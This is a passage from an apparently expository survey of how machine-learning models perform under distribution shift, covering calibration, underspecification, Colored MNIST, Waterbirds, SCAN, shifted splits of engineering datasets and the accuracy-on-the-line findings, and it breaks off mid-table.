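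Matched calibration still helped under shift on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling cut the median ECE by more than half compared with the ordinary network. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was worse at all three quartiles than no correction.

The ensembles did best overall, although dropout had a lower ECE on the advertisements. To check whether the ensembles did well merely because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and strong shifts. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

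No method stayed calibrated as the shift grew. Methods could also be confident on inputs for which no available answer was correct. Most of the digit classifiers, for example, were confident when given letters. In the DNA experiment, which mixed known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where its confidence was at least 0.9.

The digits also gave the clearest reversal, with SVI having the worst accuracy on the matched test set but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. That ranking did not hold on the other datasets, and SVI was hard to train on the larger ones. The experiment therefore only weakly supports using SVI, but it is good evidence that matched scores can mislead.

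### The same training with different random seeds

The disagreement between networks that makes deep ensembles useful is a problem for developers who train and release only one network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on matched test data. The model the developers get may depend on choices that seem unimportant, such as the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting weights and other random parts of training.

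Their experiment is simple. They train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the seed, and check that the matched scores stay about the same. Then they give every model a *stress test*, which is one of three things:

- a comparison of accuracy between subgroups of the ordinary test set
- a test on shifted data, such as ImageNet-C
- a check on whether a specific edit to one input changes the output when it shouldn't

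The spread of the stress-test scores matters more here than their average. If every model's score drops by the same amount, the wrong feature may be useful for predicting the training labels. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, so a model has to use them to get the best matched accuracy, and retraining with another seed would not help. If the scores vary widely, both better and worse solutions were consistent with the training data and the matched test, and which one a model learned depended partly on the seed.

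D'Amour and colleagues found such spreads in all four areas where they ran the experiment on deep networks: computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. This is direct evidence that two models can score the same on matched data and differ elsewhere, as in the hypothetical cow-and-camel example. Judging a training method by one trained network's score on shifted data is therefore risky. Some spread would appear by chance even between equally good models. On a stress test with 500 items, two such models that each make independent errors 30% of the time will typically differ by about three points.

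The result is partly encouraging, because some of the models that are equally accurate on the matched test set do better on the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers should test for the behaviour they need and look for ways to steer training towards it.

### Colored MNIST

Researchers can also plant a spurious correlation in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST for this purpose, with the task of telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The procedure in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) first swaps the labels of a random 25% of the images. The images are then coloured red or green so that the colour matches the final label for 90% of images in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

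A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all three sets, because a quarter of the labels are swapped. One that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the combined training data but 10% at test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the label its shape suggests and one for its colour, and confirms that ordinary training on this reduced data gives a model that is wrong in 90% of test cases.

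In the two-bit version, the best model for the combined training data always answers according to colour, but it is more confident when the shape agrees.

| Colour and shape | Model's confidence | Share of matched data | Correct on matched data | Share of shifted data | Correct on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 0.94 | 67.5% | 94% | 30% | 25% |
| disagree | 0.65 | 32.5% | 65% | 70% | 4% |

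The model is perfectly calibrated on matched data. On the shifted data, its accuracy falls from 85% to 10% but its average confidence falls only from 0.85 to 0.74, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.64.

The model's *AUROC*, the usual score for error detection, is 0.75 on both datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. However, the score is of little practical help after the shift. If the system kept only the confident predictions and sent the rest to a person, three quarters of those it kept would still be wrong.

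Colored MNIST makes failure almost certain because it is designed so that colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. It shows that ordinary training will use a spurious correlation when doing so improves training accuracy, but not how often real data contain one this strong. The swapped labels also make the shift different from that in the simpler coloured digits discussed earlier, where shape determined the label. Colour now gives information about the label that shape does not, and the relationship between colour and label reverses at test. As *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) notes, p(y | x) therefore changes, which makes this a conditional shift. The paper also constructs a variant with covariate shift by leaving the labels unchanged and selecting which combinations of digit and colour enter each dataset.

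### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, in which they deliberately correlated the type of bird with the background. They cut waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or land, usually the one that matched the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

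Errors on such a small group barely affect average accuracy. Getting 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong would add only about half a percentage point to a model's overall error at the training proportions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four combinations of bird and background. If only the proportions of the four groups change, the model's accuracy can't fall below this figure, apart from sampling noise.

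The experiments compared ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises the average error on the training data, with *group DRO*, which minimises the error on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO requires a background label for every training image, but not for the test images.

| Training | Measure against overfitting | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
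|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | default | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO | default | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| ERM | strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO | strong penalty on large weights | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| ERM | early stop to training | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO | early stop to training | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The last two rows show a much larger reversal than any on ImageNet-C. ERM is 0.6 points ahead on average accuracy but 79 points behind on the worst group.

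Group DRO did less well with the default settings because both networks had learned the training images perfectly, including the 56 rare ones, which left almost no error in any group for the method to reduce. A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from memorising the images, so training has to trade one group's errors against another's.

As with the cows and camels, splitting the matched results by background reveals the weakness. Sagawa and colleagues knew to split them this way because they had inserted the backgrounds themselves.

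### Newer evidence on calibration and error detection

These experiments are several years old. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) object that most recent work on calibration under shift still relies entirely on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner.

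Their results support Ovadia and colleagues on the main points. Ensembles still improved calibration under shift, although each combined three models from a varied pool rather than ten copies of one design. Networks that started from large pretrained models were much better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

The conflict between matched and shifted calibration appeared again with ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it after averaging gave better calibration on matched data in five of the eight tasks. Developers who chose the order by ECE on matched data would often pick the one that calibrates worse on shifted data.

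For single models, temperature scaling can do better than it did in 2019. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data they used to set the temperature. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical images, but it often worsened calibration on matched data and tended to make ensembles worse. They also tested a newer method that had used such extra images to get the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It had no significant advantage over temperature scaling when both used the same images, so its earlier lead may well have come from the extra data.

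Error detection can degrade less than accuracy, as it did in the Colored MNIST calculation. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The *Dice score* measures how much the network's marking overlaps with an expert's. It is twice the number of pixels that both mark as vessel, divided by the number the network marks plus the number the expert marks. Maganti added noise and blur to the test images, and for the strong shift also cut the resolution to a quarter. A deferral rule then sent the most uncertain pixels of each image to a person.

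| Shift | Dice | AUROC of uncertainty | Fall in error rate after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Maganti points out that Dice fell by 75% under strong shift but the AUROC by only 14%. This comparison makes the uncertainty estimates look better than they are, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC's margin above 0.5 fell by about 42%, which is still less than the fall in Dice. The last column matters more to a clinic. Deferring pixels at random would leave the error rate unchanged on average, and under mild shift the uncertainty estimates did only slightly better than that.

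The numbers are also not very reliable. The test set has only 20 images, and deferral oddly worked better under the strong shift than under the mild one. Even on unaltered images, dropout with 30 passes has an AUROC of 0.722 in one of Maganti's comparisons and 0.838 in another. This difference is slightly larger than the drop from no shift to strong shift. The study is a useful example of accuracy and error detection diverging, but it can't establish how much they usually diverge.

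### Artificial changes and real ones

An experimenter who alters the test data knows what caused the result, but has also chosen which alterations to include and how strong to make them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. ImageNet-C has no measurements of these frequencies, so its mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally. A warehouse camera may often face dim light and never snow, so a network with a worse mCE could be the better choice for it.

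Real shifts also tend to change several things together. In the chest X-ray task of Roschewitz and colleagues, the scanner, the patients and the frequency of disease all differ between the two sources. Blurring the X-rays from one hospital would leave the patients and their diseases the same, so it would not test how a model performs when disease frequency changes. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings from synthetic shifts may not hold for realistic ones, a problem other researchers have studied with natural variants of ImageNet. A newer concern, which motivated the LAION-C benchmark, is that training data drawn from much of the web may already include many blurred and noisy pictures.

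Maganti's study also tests networks trained on the same retinal dataset on two other datasets, which allows a small direct comparison between artificial and real shifts. Both datasets involve different cameras and patients, and one includes only children. Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73 on both, and the AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. The "mild" artificial shift had lowered Dice about four times as much and removed most of the benefit of deferral, so predictions based on it would have been far too pessimistic for those two sites. Other artificial changes could just as easily be too mild, and there is no way to tell whether a change is too mild or too severe without data from the new site.

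## Experiments that divide existing data along a known variable

Researchers can also create a shift without altering any data, by changing which examples go into the training set. Suppose an engineer has measured the strength of a thousand pieces of concrete of different ages. A random split puts young and old concrete into both the training set and the test set. If the engineer instead trains a model only on concrete up to 28 days old and tests it on older concrete, the test measures how well it predicts long-term strength from early measurements. Both experiments use the same measurements, so the engineer can compare the two scores directly.

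### SCAN

An early example from language is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A model must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. A grammar generates the commands and gives each one a single correct translation, which stays the same however the researchers divide the data.

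Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the usual design for machine translation, in 180 configurations. On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best configuration translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. Training on a random 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. They then trained the networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. The best configuration on this split got 20.8% right, and the one that had done best overall got 13.8%. Nearly all of its correct answers were for the shortest sequences in the test set.

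To check whether the networks were stopping too early, Lake and Baroni also gave them the correct length of each answer. This raised the score of the best configuration from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the other configuration reached only 23.6%. The best configuration for long sequences was also much smaller than the best one on the random split, so developers who chose a configuration by its random-split score would have missed it.

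In another split, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs appear in every combination. The test set contains combinations such as "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks reach 12.5% accuracy when they need a systematic rule of this kind, compared with 100% on the random split.

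Researchers have since built systems that solve SCAN. One of them, in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), reached 99.59% after training on randomly generated grammars, but ordinary transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that many near-perfect methods depend on extra training data or on special designs that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy fell with both as the required sequences got longer.

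### The engineering shift ladder

SCAN measures accuracy only. Lawal and colleagues used the same approach to test prediction intervals, with seven engineering datasets and three kinds of split, which they call a shift ladder. For a power plant whose output depends on the air temperature, the three splits are:

- **Random split:** the model trains on some of the coolest 75% of hours and is tested on the others.
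- **Soft shift:** the training and test data both cover all temperatures, but the test hours tend to be hotter. An hour one standard deviation cooler than average has an 82% chance of going into the training data, and an hour one standard deviation hotter has an 18% chance.
- **Hard shift:** the model trains on the coolest 75% of hours and is tested on the hottest 25%.

The table gives the hard shift for each dataset. The last column shows how many times larger the typical prediction error was under hard shift than on the random split, as a median over 11 methods.

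| Prediction | Training data | Test data | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | up to 28 days old | older than 28 days | 3.6 |
| Heating needs of a building | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% | 5.6 |
| Output of a power plant | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% | 1.4 |
| Water resistance of a yacht | lower speeds | higher speeds | 70 |
| Wear in a ship's turbine | up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14 |
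| Remaining life of a jet engine | compressor faults | compressor and fan faults | 1.4 |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | before December 2004 | from December 2004 | 2 |

In the first five datasets, the model has to extrapolate beyond the inputs it trained on. The last two have conditional shifts, and their training and test inputs largely overlap.

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods for producing 95% intervals. Three are Bayesian: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and dropout. Two others are a deep ensemble of five networks and NGBoost, which uses decision trees to predict an average and a spread. Three more predict the interval's limits directly, and the remaining four are conformal methods. The researchers tuned every method on training data only and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows average results for seven of the methods, with interval width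 as a multiple of the full range of values in the dataset.

| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
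| Conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 (answered cases only) | 0.36 |

On the random split, all four conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the test points on every dataset, but NGBoost's intervals were too narrow even without a shift. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only a little for most methods, but coverage in the worst subgroup was often 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. In the concrete dataset, the subgroups are age bands, and the worst is usually the oldest.

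Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. The average over these methods was 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two conditional shifts. Only the air-quality data come from a real deployment over time. On these data, the Gaussian process covered at least 0.93 of the held-out hours from before December, but only 0.69 to 0.74 of the hours in each month from December to March, a drop that the matched test did not predict.

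The weighted conformal method abstains when its interval becomes infinite. Under soft shift, it kept its coverage in the cases it answered, in line with the theory. However, it abstained on 26% of the concrete, 54% of the buildings and 76% of the yacht measurements. Lawal and colleagues repeated the soft-shift test with exact weights on six datasets, and the method abstained on 28% of cases instead of 26%. The abstentions therefore come from the small number of effective calibration examples, not from errors in estimating the weights.

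Under hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of test points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets, where abstaining is reasonable. In the concrete dataset, it answered only about eight cases per run, so its coverage of 0.67 there is unreliable. On the two conditional shifts, it answered 63% of the engine cases and 32% of the sensor cases, and covered at least 0.95 of those. Its guarantee doesn't apply to conditional shifts, so it could easily do badly on another dataset of this kind.

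### Why the intervals failed

Lawal and colleagues trace the failures to three mechanisms. The first is that decision trees predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. In the building data, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, when the true average was 25.4. Their intervals didn't shift either, and the tree-based methods covered only 2% to 4% of the test points. Conformal calibration couldn't correct this because it sets interval width from errors at lower glazing, where the trees were accurate.

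Gaussian processes had a different problem, which was that their coverage depended on the *kernel*. They predict from the training examples closest to the new input, and the kernel is the formula that sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from the training data, the prediction returns towards an average and the interval widens. On the ship data, the default kernel's intervals covered every test point but were twice as wide as the full range of values, too wide to be useful to the engineer. Tuning on the training data selected another kernel, which reduced coverage to 0.80. The same change of kernel on the building data raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48.

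The networks in the deep ensembles disagreed more where their errors were larger, but not by enough, so the intervals were too narrow. Lawal and colleagues measured how closely interval width followed error size using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.65 under hard shift, although coverage was only 0.60. Widening every interval by the same factor could restore the coverage, but the right factor depends on errors under the new conditions. The study did not test whether a factor chosen on the training data would work.

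These mechanisms help explain why tuning was unreliable. For eight methods, Lawal and colleagues compared the improvement from tuning on validation data with the improvement on test data, using a proper score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 on the random split and 0.40 under soft shift, but only 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned model beat the default settings in 49% of cases. Developers who improve their intervals on matched data therefore can't assume that they have improved them for a hotter summer or older concrete.

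The study gives less evidence about which method is best. A statistical test found no significant difference between methods on the random split (p = 0.23) or under hard shift (p = 0.63), and it has little power with seven datasets. Lawal and colleagues write that rankings "dissolve" under hard shift, but the experiment did not establish a ranking on the random split either.

The study has other limits, most of which Lawal and colleagues state. Each dataset has one dividing variable and one threshold. Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from a towing tank. Training sets contain at most 3,000 examples, and the researchers tried at most 12 settings for each method. The paper is a preprint, some of its references are still marked as needing verification, and the code will not be public until the paper is published.

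### Leaving out a whole dataset

Dividing the jet-engine data by engine instead of by record also changed coverage. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated split conformal intervals on single records from engines that the model had trained on, coverage on new engines was 0.90, compared with 0.96 when they kept each engine's records together.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this idea to entire datasets. The classifiers use a language model's internal activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin combined 18 datasets, with 105,000 prompts in total, and merged two closely related ones for testing. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, he trained a classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

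The main score is the AUC (also called AUROC), which is the share of pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt in which the classifier ranks the malicious prompt higher. It was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the training datasets but 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 0.3% to nearly 9%. With three other language models, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

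Six of the 17 merged datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so on a matched test a classifier can often get the right answer just by recognising the source. Accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both kinds, so this is not the whole explanation. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one of these datasets, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

The AUC on unseen datasets could slightly overstate the problem. It combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for each. Combining the scores can therefore put prompts scored by different classifiers in the wrong order, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Fomin also warns that the result depends on which datasets are included. If several come from similar methods, leaving one out is too easy a test.

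### ControlledShifts

For some tasks there are several sensible ways to divide the data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, divided one set of about 45,000 driving scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, in three ways. The models had to predict where vehicles would go next. Each benchmark keeps a different group of scenes for testing:

- *BackgroundAgents* uses the 15% of scenes with the most road users that don't affect the car's own driving.
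- *EgoSafeShift* uses the 15% with the highest score for potential danger to the car.
- *Environments* uses scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight roads.

BackgroundAgents also removes the irrelevant road users from its test scenes, so it changes the data as well as the split.

Navarro and colleagues trained four models on each benchmark and on a uniform random split. They also trained a "naive" model that uses only the car's own past path. Under the uniform split, errors barely differed between validation and test scenes. On the three shifted benchmarks, the average error in the predicted final position was 11% to 21% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes.

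The researchers then calculated two scores for each model. *Quality* compares its errors with those of the naive model, and *stability* compares them with its own errors under the uniform split. For each error measure, they divide the reference error by the model's error, once on the validation scenes (ρ_seen) and once on the shifted test scenes (ρ_unseen). They take the geometric mean of the two ratios and average it over M = 5 error measures:

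score = (1/M) Σ √(ρ_seen · ρ_unseen).

A score above 1 means that the model did better than its reference. Averaging over the three benchmarks gives these results:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model's performance drops the least, but it is by far the least accurate. A developer who looked only at the drop would choose it, so a robustness score also needs to include the level of performance.

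Averaging the error measures can hide important changes. On BackgroundAgents, Wayformer has an overall stability of 0.92, but about 0.87 for the final position alone. The overall score is higher because its predicted paths come close to other road users less often. This may be only because the test scenes have fewer road users left in them.

The naive model's stability on Environments was 1.19. Its final-position error was lower on the held-out roads (7.7 metres) than on the uniform test (10.7 metres), presumably because straight roads are easier to predict. Stability scores therefore depend on both how unfamiliar the scenes are and how hard they are to predict. A model trained on many scenes of the same kind would help separate the two effects.

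### The choice of dividing variable

A sceptic can object that the experimenter decides how large the gap will be. If Lawal and colleagues had divided the concrete data by cement content, or at 90 days instead of 28, their intervals might have covered far more or far fewer test points.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) split several datasets by the same rule, moving every example with an extreme value of either of the two most influential numerical variables into the test set. On Californian housing data, a random split had shown almost no difference between a single network and a deep ensemble. Under the new split, the network's typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.54, while the ensemble's rose only to 0.18. On a diabetes dataset, the errors hardly changed, so the same rule was nearly useless there.

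Different rules for splitting the same data can also give very different results, so anyone who wants a large gap can search for a split that produces one. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) tested a method on SCAN that scored 82% on the "jump" split and on a similar one, but less than 52% on splits designed to make the combinations of words as different as possible between training and test. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) grouped hate-speech posts by their internal representations in a language model and kept whole groups out of training. One way of choosing the groups caused large drops in scores that varied a lot between runs. Another reliably lowered scores further, on one dataset to the level of random guessing or below.

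A hard split may also test something other than what its designers intended. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argue in *Jump to better conclusions* that this is sometimes true of SCAN. They reversed the task, so that models had to translate actions into commands, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

The size of the gap also depends on the reference score. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of time-series benchmarks, gives an artificial example in which a model's accuracy on shifted data is 10%. The gap is 75 points relative to its accuracy on the training distribution, but 65 points relative to the accuracy of a model that also trained on data like the test data. The second figure is more useful because it excludes accuracy that no model could achieve on the shifted data. The engineering shift ladder doesn't include this comparison,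 so some of the growth in error at high yacht speeds may come from measurements that are hard for any model to predict.

The objection is weaker against the claim that matched scores don't carry over to other data. One reasonable split on which they fail to carry over is enough to disprove the general claim that they do, and engineers do need to predict the strength of old concrete from data on young concrete. The experimenter should choose the split to fit the intended use, before seeing the results. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) also concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) requires developers to justify and document how they split data when they test the detection of unfamiliar inputs this way.

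Researchers can also check which kind of split best predicts performance on new data. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues did this for seven language tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020). They compared random splits with two deliberately difficult ones, which held out either the longest sentences or a group of sentences as different as possible from the rest. They then tested the models on new samples of similar text, such as news headlines from a later year.

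The random split overestimated the score on new samples for all seven tasks, the split by length for five and the split by difference for four. These last two, the difficult splits, therefore usually did not underestimate the score. The mean squared gap between the predicted and actual scores was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the split by length and 0.011 for the split by difference. But all three were far too high on a task of detecting swapped words, where the score was 0.81 on the random split, about 0.70 on both difficult splits and 0.45 on the new samples.

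*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) tested models that divide words into meaningful parts in 19 languages and found a different pattern. Random splits better predicted performance on new samples drawn at random from the same dataset, but difficult splits were better predictors when the new samples were chosen to be difficult. The two studies are compatible because Søgaard and colleagues took their new samples from other sources or later dates.

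Søgaard and colleagues also found a case where the model that scored higher on random splits scored lower on the new sample. When they removed the final layer of a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on the random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

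## Does matched accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

The reversal that Søgaard and colleagues found in their word-labelling program was tiny. If reversals are usually this small, matched splits may still be good enough for choosing between models. A developer making that choice needs to know which model will do best after a shift, but often doesn't need to know exactly how well it will do. Probably the best evidence for matched splits comes from several large comparisons between 2019 and 2021, which found that models with higher matched accuracy nearly always had higher shifted accuracy too.

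### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the public test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the high scores would hold on new images from the same sources. Their earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on new CIFAR-10 images.

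The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they drew candidate images from the same larger collection as the original, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images.

The researchers built ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, from photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk picked out the pictures of a given class from grids of 48. The share of workers who pick a picture is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some of the original test images, so the researchers could match the new selection frequencies to the old ones.

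| Data | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
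| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain, but the models' ranking barely changed.

One possible cause of the accuracy drop was *adaptive overfitting*, where researchers reuse a test set so often that their models come to fit its peculiarities. This should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning. But each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test sets went with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation, though they can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

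The researchers think the new images were slightly harder. To test how much image selection matters, they made two other versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, and removed incorrect labels from all three. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the version with matched selection frequencies, 3.2 points below on the version limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above on the version with the most frequently picked pictures. Even people who try hard to collect matched test data can therefore end up with a shift that lowers accuracy by about 12 points.

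### Accuracy on the line

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues fitted the line new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7. This can't hold everywhere, because a model with 40% original accuracy would get about −5% on the new images. They got a better fit with the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

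On the probit scale, PyramidNet falls from 2.14 to 1.70 and the random-features model from 1.06 to 0.62. Both drops are about 0.45, although in accuracy they are 2.9 and 12.5 points. For each of the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main table, the probit drop is between 0.42 and 0.47. The newer models' smaller drop in accuracy is therefore partly due to the scale used to measure it, as in the comparison of AlexNet and ResNet on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet, the probit drop is a little larger for the best network (0.36) than for AlexNet (0.31). A little adaptive overfitting would produce that pattern, but the effect is much too small to change the overall ranking.

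Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

This is a linear function of s, so the accuracies on any two such test sets lie on a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model loses the same amount on the probit scale, which is close to what happened on CIFAR-10.1. The researchers offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that all models find the same images hard, which isn't true of the cow-and-camel classifiers S and B.

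In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in many more shifts, using over 3,000 trained models. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line on the probit scale explains.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
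| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras at new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras at new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

For most of these shifts, the points lie very close to the line. In the cases that Miller and colleagues examined closely, nearest-neighbour methods lay on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The theoretical bounds would have allowed almost any pattern. Miller and colleagues conclude that if a shift follows such a line, the model that does best on the matched test is also the best choice for the shifted data.

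### Effective robustness

A line also changes what counts as evidence of robustness. If a new training method raises accuracy on shifted data, it may simply have raised accuracy everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define *effective robustness* as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(matched accuracy),

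where β gives the predicted shifted accuracy of a standard model with the same matched accuracy. They fit the line on a logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale.

This example uses two invented models and a line on which every standard model loses 0.45 on the probit scale, roughly as on CIFAR-10.1.

| Model | Matched accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.45 | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
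|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 1.28 | 0.83 | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
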